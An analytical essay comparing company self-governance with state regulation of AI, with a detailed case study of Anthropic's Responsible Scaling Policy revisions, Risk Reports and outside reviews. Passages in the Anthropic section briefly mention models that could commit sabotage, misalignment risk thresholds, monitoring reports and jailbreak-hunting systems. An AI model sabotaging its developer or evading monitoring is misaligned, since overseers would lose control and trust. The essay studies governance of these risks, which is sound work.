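# Company self-governance as an alternative to state regulation of AI: benefits and accountability gaps

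## The idea that companies can test AI policy

Private governance means rules made and enforced outside government by a company, an industry body or an independent organization. In artificial intelligence (AI), most of it so far consists of rules that developers write for themselves. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, publish policies on severe risks, sign public pledges, adjust what their chatbots will discuss with teenagers and let some outside evaluators examine their work. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but several American states have passed AI laws of their own. People have since argued over whether legislatures or the companies that make AI should be trying out rules for a technology that nobody has governed before.

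In political theory, "state regulation" covers every binding public rule, from a European Union act to a city ordinance, but in American usage it often means only regulation by the fifty states. Below, "state regulation" has the broad sense, while "state law" and "the states" refer to the fifty. The distinction matters because much of the case for company rules consists of objections to statutes from states such as New York and Colorado, and an argument that New York may not govern the whole country does not rule out regulation by Congress.

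### Frazier's case for companies as laboratories

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis defended American federalism by arguing that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." In August 2025 Kevin Frazier, the AI Innovation and Law Fellow at Texas Law, argued that companies may now be better laboratories than states for AI policy. He made this argument in two linked essays for The Regulatory Review, *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* and *The Case for Private AI Governance*.

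Training a model takes months, the argument goes, and a developer cannot train one version for New York and another for Colorado, so a state law that changes training changes the product for everybody. Frazier had in mind New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and the Colorado AI Act. He expected similar trouble with AI agents, programs that act for a user across the web, if each state sets its own rule on when an agent must disclose what it is.

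Frazier also objects on democratic grounds. A Texan who has to live with a New York rule did not elect the New York legislature and cannot vote it out. Moving to another state, the usual American answer to bad local government, does not help if one state's law shapes the product in all fifty. Frazier sees a "savior complex" in legislators who defend such laws as a service to the nation, and quotes the sponsor of the New York act, who hoped to protect "everyone in the city, state, country, and world." He reads that as a tacit admission that New York was trying to regulate beyond its borders, which he believes the Constitution forbids even when Congress has not acted.

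On this account, a company's customers are better off than the Texan because they can leave. In a market where firms of all sizes enter and exit, each firm offers a different set of rules along with its product, and users buy from the firms whose rules they like.

Frazier claims that companies also learn more than states from what they try. Even a small startup may have more users than Wyoming has residents, and a Google trial on people from many countries probably yields more information than a trial on the residents of Maine. Companies constantly measure the effects of their decisions and employ staff to do so, such as OpenAI's product policy team. They can change a rule without the notice-and-comment procedure that public agencies must follow. Their rules also vary between apps, whereas states increasingly copy untested model legislation. Frazier adds that states often lack any routine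 for reviewing old laws, so a failed "experiment" may never end. Complying with many laws at once is also expensive. Lawyers' fees for even a small task, such as updating a privacy policy, can take about ten percent of a startup's monthly budget.

Frazier's argument depends on a competitive market, which he calls an "admittedly large caveat." He also concedes that his description of company experiments is "rosy," since some firms prefer to keep their experiments private. A company may even have reason to hide a success, because a safeguard that works well for the public may cost too much revenue to keep. As a remedy, he proposes the regulatory sandbox, in which a state temporarily relaxes some rules for a company in exchange for supervision and data. Frazier would go further and let the state direct participants to run particular trials, such as trials of different privacy disclosures.

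Frazier ultimately recommends that companies experiment and that a public body, usually a state, be entitled to the results. This changes the claim considerably, because he himself calls private experimentation by companies alone limited.

### Ball's argument from ignorance

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made a case for private governance that does not depend on the Constitution. In the Hyperdimensional post *On Private Governance*, which also announced his consulting role at Fathom, a nonprofit working on AI governance, Ball argued that "we do not currently know how to govern AI." He wrote that nobody knows how to formally evaluate whether an AI system is safe or reliable, and that people say a human should stay "in the loop" without being able to say what that means in practice. In his view, a government should generally not use law to pursue an objective it cannot define.

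Ball argues that the first rules will probably be wrong, so whoever writes them must be able to change them quickly. Governments have good reason to move slowly, because they can seize property and imprison people, and the rule of law requires that their commands stay predictable. A private body has no such powers, so it can revise its rules as it learns. Once private bodies have found out what works, government may write the best practices into law, or leave those bodies in place and supervise them.

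Ball limits the claim to the present ("for now") and asks that America rely on private governance "just as much, if not more," than on law. He distinguishes private governance from governance by industry. He says developers must take part because they have much of the knowledge, but the institutions he envisions would draw on many parts of society and might compete with one another. He calls the trust this requires a risk, and wants transparency rules and government oversight to limit that risk.

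A rule that a company writes, applies and revises on its own is governance by industry. If it fails, that is stronger evidence against Frazier's claim about companies than against Ball's claim about institutions, few of which exist yet.

Ball's premise that nobody can formally evaluate the safety of an AI system also applies to companies, though he does not discuss this. A company's policy experiment is only as good as the measure of its outcome, and revising rules quickly helps only if the company can see its errors. Ball also compares AI regulation to environmental permits for a Mars colony, a concern that can wait until the settlers have food and water. A reader commenting under the post replied that some proposed AI rules exist precisely to keep people alive.

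Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, raised another concern in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch in 2025. He was discussing a California bill under which state-licensed private regulators would vet developers. He argued that legislators who hand over AI governance lose the incentive to understand it, and that government's present weakness then becomes permanent. He accepts private governance only if the state also makes a serious effort to build its own expertise. Ball, who counts weak state capacity as one of America's two main problems in this field, would probably agree, but the two differ over how long government can wait.

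### The constitutional premise after the pork case

Frazier's first step depends on a rule against state laws that reach beyond the state's borders. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this an unwritten limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which stops them from unduly restricting interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. Some older decisions seemed to go further and prohibit any state law whose practical effect was to control commerce outside the state.

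The Supreme Court took up that idea in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12, which voters adopted in 2018, bans the sale in the state of whole pork from pigs bred in conditions the law defines as cruel, such as when the mother could not turn around freely. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states, who had no vote on the measure, would bear most of the cost. Their lawyers asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws with such effects, which is close to the rule Frazier's argument requires.

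All nine justices refused. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the Court, found that the older cases had concerned protectionism, such as a New York law that required liquor distillers to charge no more in New York than they charged elsewhere. The Court observed that virtually all state laws have effects in other states. It let California's law stand because the law placed the same burdens on pork producers inside and outside the state.

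Some limit on state power survives. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. The justices split over this test. As the Congressional Research Service explained in *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), five of them thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and a different group of six thought judges could weigh such burdens against a law's benefits, but there was no majority for sending the case back. Chief Justice Roberts left room for courts to consider "sweeping" effects outside the state. The justices did not settle what happens when two states impose conflicting duties on the same company, which is the situation AI developers say they fear.

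Denning's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), an article in the Cato Institute's review of the Supreme Court's term, sums up the position in its subtitle, "Extraterritoriality Is Dead, Long Live the Dormant Commerce Clause." Industry-side lawyers have relied on the limits that remain. American Innovators Network's legal memo *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025) notes that states still may not tie their prices to prices elsewhere, and that a federal appeals court in 2025 struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it reached out-of-state sales. Neither point helps much against an AI safety law, which sets no prices.

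The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI differs from older products such as pork because its development affects interstate commerce and speech far more. A Harvard Law Review blog essay, *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026), takes the opposite view. In the early years of the web, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult content because publishers could not tell which users were in New York. Platforms now locate their users and turn features on or off by location. In 2025 the Supreme Court relied on changes in the internet when it upheld a Texas age-verification law, though it decided that case under the First Amendment.

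Both sides are partly right, because a developer can give users in Denver a different warning, filter or set of standing instructions for the model, but cannot readily give them a separately trained one. Frazier's worry therefore applies strongly to state laws that dictate training, but only weakly to laws that govern use or disclosure, such as California's requirement that developers publish safety frameworks.

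A direct test seemed to be coming in Colorado. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's AI act, which required reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) lists four constitutional claims, including that the act reached development and deployment wholly outside Colorado, where xAI has no office. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side, but on equal protection grounds. The parties then asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might rewrite the act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties in the meantime. By July Colorado had repealed the act, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump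 administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, so the law targeted by the claim was gone.

Frazier conceded in 2025 that the foundations of the rule against extraterritorial law "remain unsettled," while maintaining that an unclear rule is still a rule. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Frazier (2026) argues more broadly that more than a century of Supreme Court decisions share a principle that "has operated without a name," under which some questions are too consequential for individual states to resolve. Because Frazier had to assemble and name this principle himself, it is a proposal for courts to consider and not yet a rule that state legislators are breaking.

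The democratic complaint can stand without the constitutional one, since living under rules made by other people's representatives is a real burden. *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, by Gerken and Dawson, treats that burden as ordinary and even useful. Vermont once required labels on genetically modified food from producers with no facilities in the state, and the paper describes such spillovers as an essential part of democracy. Texans also have a remedy that Frazier's comparison passes over quickly, since they elect members of Congress, and Congress can override New York's law.

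### Who can leave a company

If the constitutional premise is weak, Frazier can no longer use it to argue that states may not experiment with policy on frontier models. He can still argue that a company answers to its users better than a distant legislature answers to strangers, but that argument depends on who bears the harm.

AI systems injure some people who have never used them. Leicht's examples in The Dispatch are fake sexual images of real people, help with biological or chemical weapons, and automated cybercrime. A woman depicted in a fake image has no subscription to cancel, and the customer who made it may be satisfied, so the market can reward the company for lacking a safeguard. Her position is roughly that of Frazier's Texan, who is affected by New York's laws but can't vote for its legislature. Congress can override New York, but the woman has no similar authority to turn to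 against the company unless Congress legislates.

Even for customers, leaving helps only if another company offers better rules. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a user who dislikes one firm's rules on how long it keeps conversations, for example, may find similar rules at the next. A business that has built its software around one model will need a strong reason to switch. Customers also have to know about a rule to leave over it, so they won't leave over a safeguard that was removed without their knowledge.

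Two of the advantages that Frazier lists, informative trials and users' freedom to leave, conflict with each other. A company with a billion users can run the most informative trial, but its users have the fewest comparable alternatives. A market of small firms would make it easier for users to leave, but each firm would have a smaller sample. In *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, an essay that predates the EU's AI Act, Wong adds that the largest firms tend to lead self-regulation because they can pay for research and advocacy. Their preferences may then become law when legislators who lack expertise borrow industry rules.

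Another difficulty is that customers leave and victims sue only after something has gone wrong. Leicht compares this to the credit rating agencies, which rated risky loans highly before 2008 and came under close scrutiny only after the crash. Fear of later losses restrains ordinary firms beforehand, but he doubts that it restrains developers who believe they are about to transform the world and may see a lawsuit several years away as trivial.

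### Two imperfect experimenters

None of this shows that states do better. Courts and law reviews have long repeated Brandeis's phrase, but the evidence that states behave like laboratories is thinner than its popularity suggests. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, list the obstacles. State officials are short of money and staff. A state that tries something new bears all the consequences of a failure, while the others can wait and copy a success. A legislator gains little from an honest test that goes badly. States still produce plenty of new policies, which Tyler and Gerken explain by arguing that networks of interest groups, activists and funders do most of the policy development and then look for a legislature to enact the result. Frazier's complaint about untested model legislation concerns the same practice. Galle and Leahy (2009) had already questioned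 the phrase in the title of their article on innovation by decentralized governments, *Laboratories of Democracy?*

*Laboratories of Democracy*, a paper in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, presents a formal model of when many small policy experiments are more informative than one big one. Local politicians who care about their careers may well try a wider range of policies than national politicians do. But decentralization is more informative only if the districts are sufficiently alike, because a policy's success in one district is a poor guide to how it will do in another that differs in relevant ways.

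These doubts apply to companies too. Frazier praises the variety of company rules, but evidence that a limit on conversation length helps users of a companionship app may not show whether it would help users of a coding tool. He expects a small firm with better rules to gain an edge that "will surely close as other firms adopt similar provisions." This is the copying problem again, because the faster rivals copy, the less a firm earns by going first. A product manager whose safeguard drives users away also has no more reason to publicize that result than a legislator has to publicize a failed policy.

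Companies and states are both flawed at testing AI policy. Companies have far better data and can act on it within days, but states can compel a reluctant firm to take part, protect people who are not its customers, and pass their laws in public. Which of these advantages matters more depends on what a trial is meant to find out.

### An invented trial

An imaginary company with a million users wants to test a new safeguard, such as a check that interrupts requests for help with fraud. It switches the safeguard on for half its users, chosen at random. After a month, its detection system has flagged 1,000 harmful uses among the 500,000 users without the safeguard (20 per 10,000) and 600 among the 500,000 with it (12 per 10,000).

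This is good evidence of its kind. With random assignment, the two halves differ only by the safeguard and by chance, and chance is easy to rule out. Counts of this sort vary by roughly their square root, so the gap of 400 cases is ten times its standard error of about √(1,000 + 600), or 40. A company with only 10,000 users and the same rates would have counted 10 cases and 6, a gap of 4 with a standard error of 4, and could not have ruled out chance. Frazier is right that scale matters, and few state agencies could run a test like this.

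However, the trial measured only flagged cases. Fraudsters might respond to the safeguard by rewording their requests, and the new wording might also get past the detection system.

| Half of the users | Harmful uses | Share that the system flags | Flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| With the safeguard | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |

The company would see the same 40 percent fall, but nobody would be safer. To tell the two situations apart, it would need a second measure that does not rely on the same detector, such as reports from banks or a manual check of a random sample of conversations.

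Another problem is that the trial counts events per user, but most victims of fraud, such as the banks' customers, are other people. One flagged conversation may represent one victim or a thousand. If the safeguard stops many amateurs but misses a few professionals, flagged cases fall while losses hardly change, and the company could not detect this from its own logs.

Companies also decide which test results to publish. Suppose the safeguard does prevent fraud, but annoys enough honest users to lower revenue by two percent. The company may drop it without telling rivals, legislators or victims what it learned about preventing fraud. Or it may run twenty such trials and announce only the one that came out best, which would mislead outsiders.

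Trials that randomize users can measure harms that occur hundreds of times a month, but not the risk that a model helps someone cause a single catastrophe, because one would expect a month without a catastrophe under almost any policy. Several of the most important rules that frontier developers have set for themselves concern such risks.

### How to judge a company rule

Companies change their rules often, but not every change is an experiment. Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, acknowledged that evidence-based AI policy has broad support but that it is hard to say what it means in practice. A workable definition of a policy experiment is a rule that someone tries in order to learn from it, with a question, a comparison, a measured outcome and a published result. The imaginary company had the first three. A firm that rewrites its safety policy because circumstances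 have changed may have none of the four, even if the rewrite is sensible.

Accountability is different from learning. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 political science article by Bovens on the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator or, in a looser sense, the public.

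By this measure, a customer who leaves supplies only one part of accountability. The company faces a consequence, sometimes a painful one, but nobody has to explain anything, and the company may never learn why the customer left. A long, candid blog post provides an explanation, but readers can do little with it. An outside evaluator may be able to ask searching questions inside the company but have no power to stop a release. On paper, Frazier's sandbox could supply all three parts, because a state agency would receive the data, could question the firm and could withdraw its permission.

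Even if a company explains itself fully and accepts penalties, it may still be unclear why the company should be the one making the rule. Legitimacy is the rightful authority to make rules for others, and it depends on who authorized the rule-maker, how it made the rule, and what the rule achieves. Frazier defends company rule-making mainly by its results, and partly by claiming that users authorize it when they choose the product. Wong grants that self-regulation can be quicker and more inventive than law, but objects to it on authorization and process, because citizens may not be invited to the discussion and may have no control over those who run it. State legislators do better on both, since they are elected and hold hearings, though only in their own state. But often nobody checks afterwards whether their laws worked.

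In the imaginary trial, the safeguard left 600 flagged cases among half a million people. The company's analysts can say how reliable that number is. But a larger sample would not settle whether 600 is few enough, because that is a choice about how to distribute harm between the honest users the safeguard burdens and the victims of fraud.

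## Anthropic's promise to pause and the rules that replaced it

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first frontier developer to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Many readers took it to contain a promise that Anthropic would stop if it could not make its next model safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that promise and explained why. Few company rules for AI come closer to a policy experiment, because Anthropic has stated what it hoped the policy would do and published its own assessment of whether each hope was met.

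### How the 2023 policy worked

In 2023, Anthropic was writing rules for models that did not exist yet. Language models then did little more than chat, and nobody knew which dangerous abilities would come first. The company therefore made if-then commitments to apply a specified safeguard once a model reached a specified capability. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model with enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. The company would then have to add stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run the model.

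Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3, which covered near-term models, in detail but left ASL-4 and above, which covered the most dangerous models, largely undefined. It planned to define those higher levels once it knew more about the models they would cover.

Under this structure, Anthropic's own rule required it to pause if a model was about to cross a threshold and the matching safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until adequate safeguards were in place.

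The promise also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, made the condition much easier to meet. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to act. Careless competitors are fairly common in a fast-moving industry, so from 2024 the promise could lapse under conditions that were likely to occur.

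People still disagree about how strong the promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 rewrite, describes the commitments to pause that Anthropic gave up as "implied". Williams and Freund report that others think the original was firmer, and add that Anthropic failed to correct readers who believed the promise was binding.

Anthropic also adjusted the policy over time. Its public log of changes records that the company checked its own compliance after the first year and found several shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy required, which was meant to ensure that a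 model six times larger in scale would still be below the threshold. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe. In the revised policy, it extended the interval between evaluations to six months and noted that nobody could yet make confident predictions about the margin.

Anthropic amended its rules again in May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into force. The ASL-3 security standard had never covered theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The amendment extended this exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general.

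Each of these changes has a sensible explanation, and outsiders know about the shortfalls only because Anthropic published them. But Anthropic relaxed the deadline, the margin and the rule on insiders after finding each hard to meet. Frazier counts the ability to change rules quickly as an advantage of private governance, but here the people who had to obey the rules could also change them without any outsider's agreement.

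### Four hopes and their results

Anthropic expected the policy to work in four ways, which it calls its "theory of change." Within the company, making safeguards a condition of launch would speed up work on them. Competitors would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws. When a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. Finally, governments would be ready to help with the most expensive safeguards by the time they were required, since one company probably can't protect a model from a hostile state's best hackers on its own.

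Anthropic listed these hopes in the same post in which it judged them, so hindsight may have shaped the list. But at least one was on record by October 2024, when the company wrote that it wanted to offer a framework that others could draw from.

The company reports that the internal mechanism worked. It built classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard for deployment, which mainly concerns people with modest resources acquiring chemical or biological weapons. These classifiers are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The company activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable.

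It is harder to tell how much of this the policy caused, because nobody can observe an Anthropic without the policy. Anthropic mentions that other companies have built similar classifiers, but they may have been following its example or responding independently to the same danger. The classifiers were also less complete than Anthropic believed when it graded itself. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap in August and retroactively revised a risk rating as a result.

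It is easier to confirm that others followed Anthropic, though the order of events alone does not show that they were imitating it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so since 2023. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same idea.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that much of the pressure on AI companies to adopt responsible practices comes from competition for recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls the general effect a "race to the top" but acknowledges that,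 while a company influences its rivals more when it is ahead, being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, is only partly persuaded. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he suspects that some candidates mention a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. His larger complaint is that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, so racing to build powerful AI in order to spread them is a poor trade. Only Anthropic and its competitors could check the recruiting story.

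### Why the thresholds did not persuade anyone

The other two hopes failed, for reasons that matter for any rule of this type. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a capability threshold, everyone would see it, and the argument for collective action would become much stronger. But it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." When models came close to a threshold, the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

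Biology is the main example. Once Claude models began to pass most of the tests of biological knowledge that Anthropic could run quickly and easily, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high either, because a model can answer questions about pathogens without being much help to an amateur in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to see what people could do with a model and real equipment. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available.

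This seriously qualifies Frazier's claim that companies learn faster than governments. A company can measure within days how a new warning affects its users. But studying whether a model would help a novice produce a pathogen takes months of laboratory work, even for a private company. A company that releases new models every few months will have replaced the model by the time it gets the answer. Ball's doubts about evaluation held even for one of the best-informed developers.

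Anthropic responded to its doubts by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This worked inside the company, but a developer that says "we cannot rule it out" gives competitors and legislators little reason to accept expensive duties.

Government help did not arrive. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level. Meanwhile, Anthropic was getting closer to needing the higher safeguards. RAND, a research institute, has published a scale of security levels for model weights. It says the top level, meant to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible."

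Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy and rewrote the policy before reaching those levels.

### The argument for weakening a promise made alone

The case for the rewrite rests on a collective action problem, in which each party would accept a burden if all the others did but loses by accepting it alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, argues that the danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do. If one of them stops to build safeguards while the others continue, powerful models still arrive, and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence the rest of the industry. A pause by one company might therefore leave the world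 less safe than if it had continued.

Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen," but calls it likely enough to prepare for. The argument also depends on facts that are hard to establish, such as how far ahead the company is, how careless its rivals are and how much its own research reduces the danger. The company judges those facts itself, and it earns revenue if it concludes that it should carry on. So almost any company in a race could use the same argument against almost any safeguard. The argument may still be right, and Williams and Freund, who have no revenue at stake, accept that the problem is real.

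Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of competition, since a rival that did not pause would have gained customers. Frazier, however, relies on competition to keep companies honest about their rules.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic also writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation. After two and a half years of writing its own rules, the company with the most ambitious voluntary rule thus concluded that its most demanding safeguards needed public regulation.

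### What Anthropic now promises

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The policy names four thresholds and lists both sets of measures for each.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
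| Models significantly help expert-backed teams to make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on likely threats | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| Models have enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage | Describe their abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that the models will not commit such sabotage |
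| Models automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log and analyze all critical AI development, test the models' alignment, and publish reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers top-tier states, the developer's own insiders up to its chief executive, and the models themselves |

RAND's Level 4 is meant to protect weights against theft by state-level attackers. The old policy committed Anthropic to meeting it in the future, while the new policy recommends it to the industry. In the third row, Anthropic promises only to describe the situation, although it says it expects to meet the recommended standard.

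An appendix on competitors still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. If it has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case and it cannot yet match them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but need not delay. Neither condition for a delay covers the usual case, in which several companies are close together and some are more careful than others.

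To make up for the lost promise, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will publicly grade itself on them and try not to lower a goal merely because it missed it.

The best example of the method among these goals dates from February 2026, when Anthropic set out to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards. By January 1, 2027, the system was to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company compared the system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met on October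 6. This meets every condition for a policy experiment, although Anthropic both set the test and judged the result. Other goals were easier. One was to launch a set of ambitious security projects, which Anthropic marked as complete in April after launching them.

Risk Reports are the larger innovation. Developers already publish a system card with each new model, describing its abilities and test results. In a Risk Report, Anthropic also gives an overall assessment of its safeguards, the danger its models pose and the gaps between the two, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It promises to publish one every three to six months. The reports cover every public model and any internally deployed model that poses significant extra risk, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale autonomous research.

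Anthropic's experts draft the report, and separate staff criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and how to proceed with development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the company's directors. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers impose similar risks anyway.

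### When outsiders must see a Risk Report

Under version 3.0, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that a reasonable safety researcher could no longer judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year.

Combining the two conditions makes some sense, since anyone can criticize a report published in full. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its own officers, board or Trust decide whether the cuts are significant. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board does and have thirty days to comment, so the chief executive may already have approved it before they respond. They can publish harsh criticism, including of the cuts, but they cannot block a model.

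Anthropic tried out reviews before its rules required any. In the first, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the February report's section on automated research and concluded that the evidence did not support the finding of very low risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and expected Anthropic to revise the text.

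The exchange was useful because METR, an outsider with access to unpublished material, asked hard questions, found an error and published its objections. In Bovens's terms, METR passed judgement as a forum would, but the only consequence it could impose was embarrassment.

### GovAI's objections and its reasons for approval

Williams and Freund report that their first reaction to version 3 was rather negative, but that they came to like it better after a closer look. Their main worry was the loss of the promise to pause. A company that breaks such a promise will face scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but one that admits high risk in a report and releases the model anyway will probably attract much less attention. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning, because it would cost the company so much. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the escape clause would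 have allowed it not to.

They also expect some of the damage to come from other developers imitating Anthropic. Many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and if Anthropic calls its old promise unrealistic, they may drop theirs without adding anything in return. The race to the top relies on companies copying the leader's stricter rules, but they can also copy its decision to weaken them.

Several of their objections are that Anthropic left out commitments it could easily have made. It could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. It could also have pledged to work with new auditing organizations, which would have encouraged people to found them. As it is, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund add that a company that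 blames a collective action problem ought to campaign for regulation to solve it, and that Anthropic seemed to be doing less than its own argument required. Amodei partly met this objection in November 2026, when he proposed federal legislation with mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models.

They approve of Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and offer something else, partly because they thought the alternatives were worse. Keeping the promise and honoring it would have meant falling behind. Keeping it but using the escape clause when the time came would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the danger. They also note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed, or the risks of its internal models, in such a structured way.

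Williams and Freund also report an argument about incentives that Anthropic used in its own defense. Under the old policy, a company that declared a threshold crossed had to adopt expensive safeguards or pause, and the company itself decided whether to declare it. The stricter these consequences were, the more reason the company had to find the evidence still inconclusive, which might give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

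Anthropic's conduct just before the rewrite illustrates the problem. The old policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to produce an "affirmative case," a positive argument that it had reduced the risk of misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic records that on February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, it abolished the threshold and the accompanying duty in version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic was not hiding the issue, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had found the threshold uncrossed. But an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic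 had dropped the threshold because it was badly drawn or because one of the company's models was about to cross it.

### Five versions and a crossed threshold

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit. At the end of that month, version 3.2 loosened the narrow triggers of version 3.0 by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2.

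The threshold for automated research changed the most. "Compress two years of progress into one" could mean that researchers become twice as productive or that models improve twice as fast. The second is a much stronger claim, because doubling research effort does not usually double the results. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the second meaning. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Doubling that rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, so effective scale would grow about 9 × 9 = 81 times.

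Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it observes such a doubling *or expects one*, and automation plausibly accounts for much of it. Anthropic must measure the doubling against the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed significantly to the research. A separate test is whether models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

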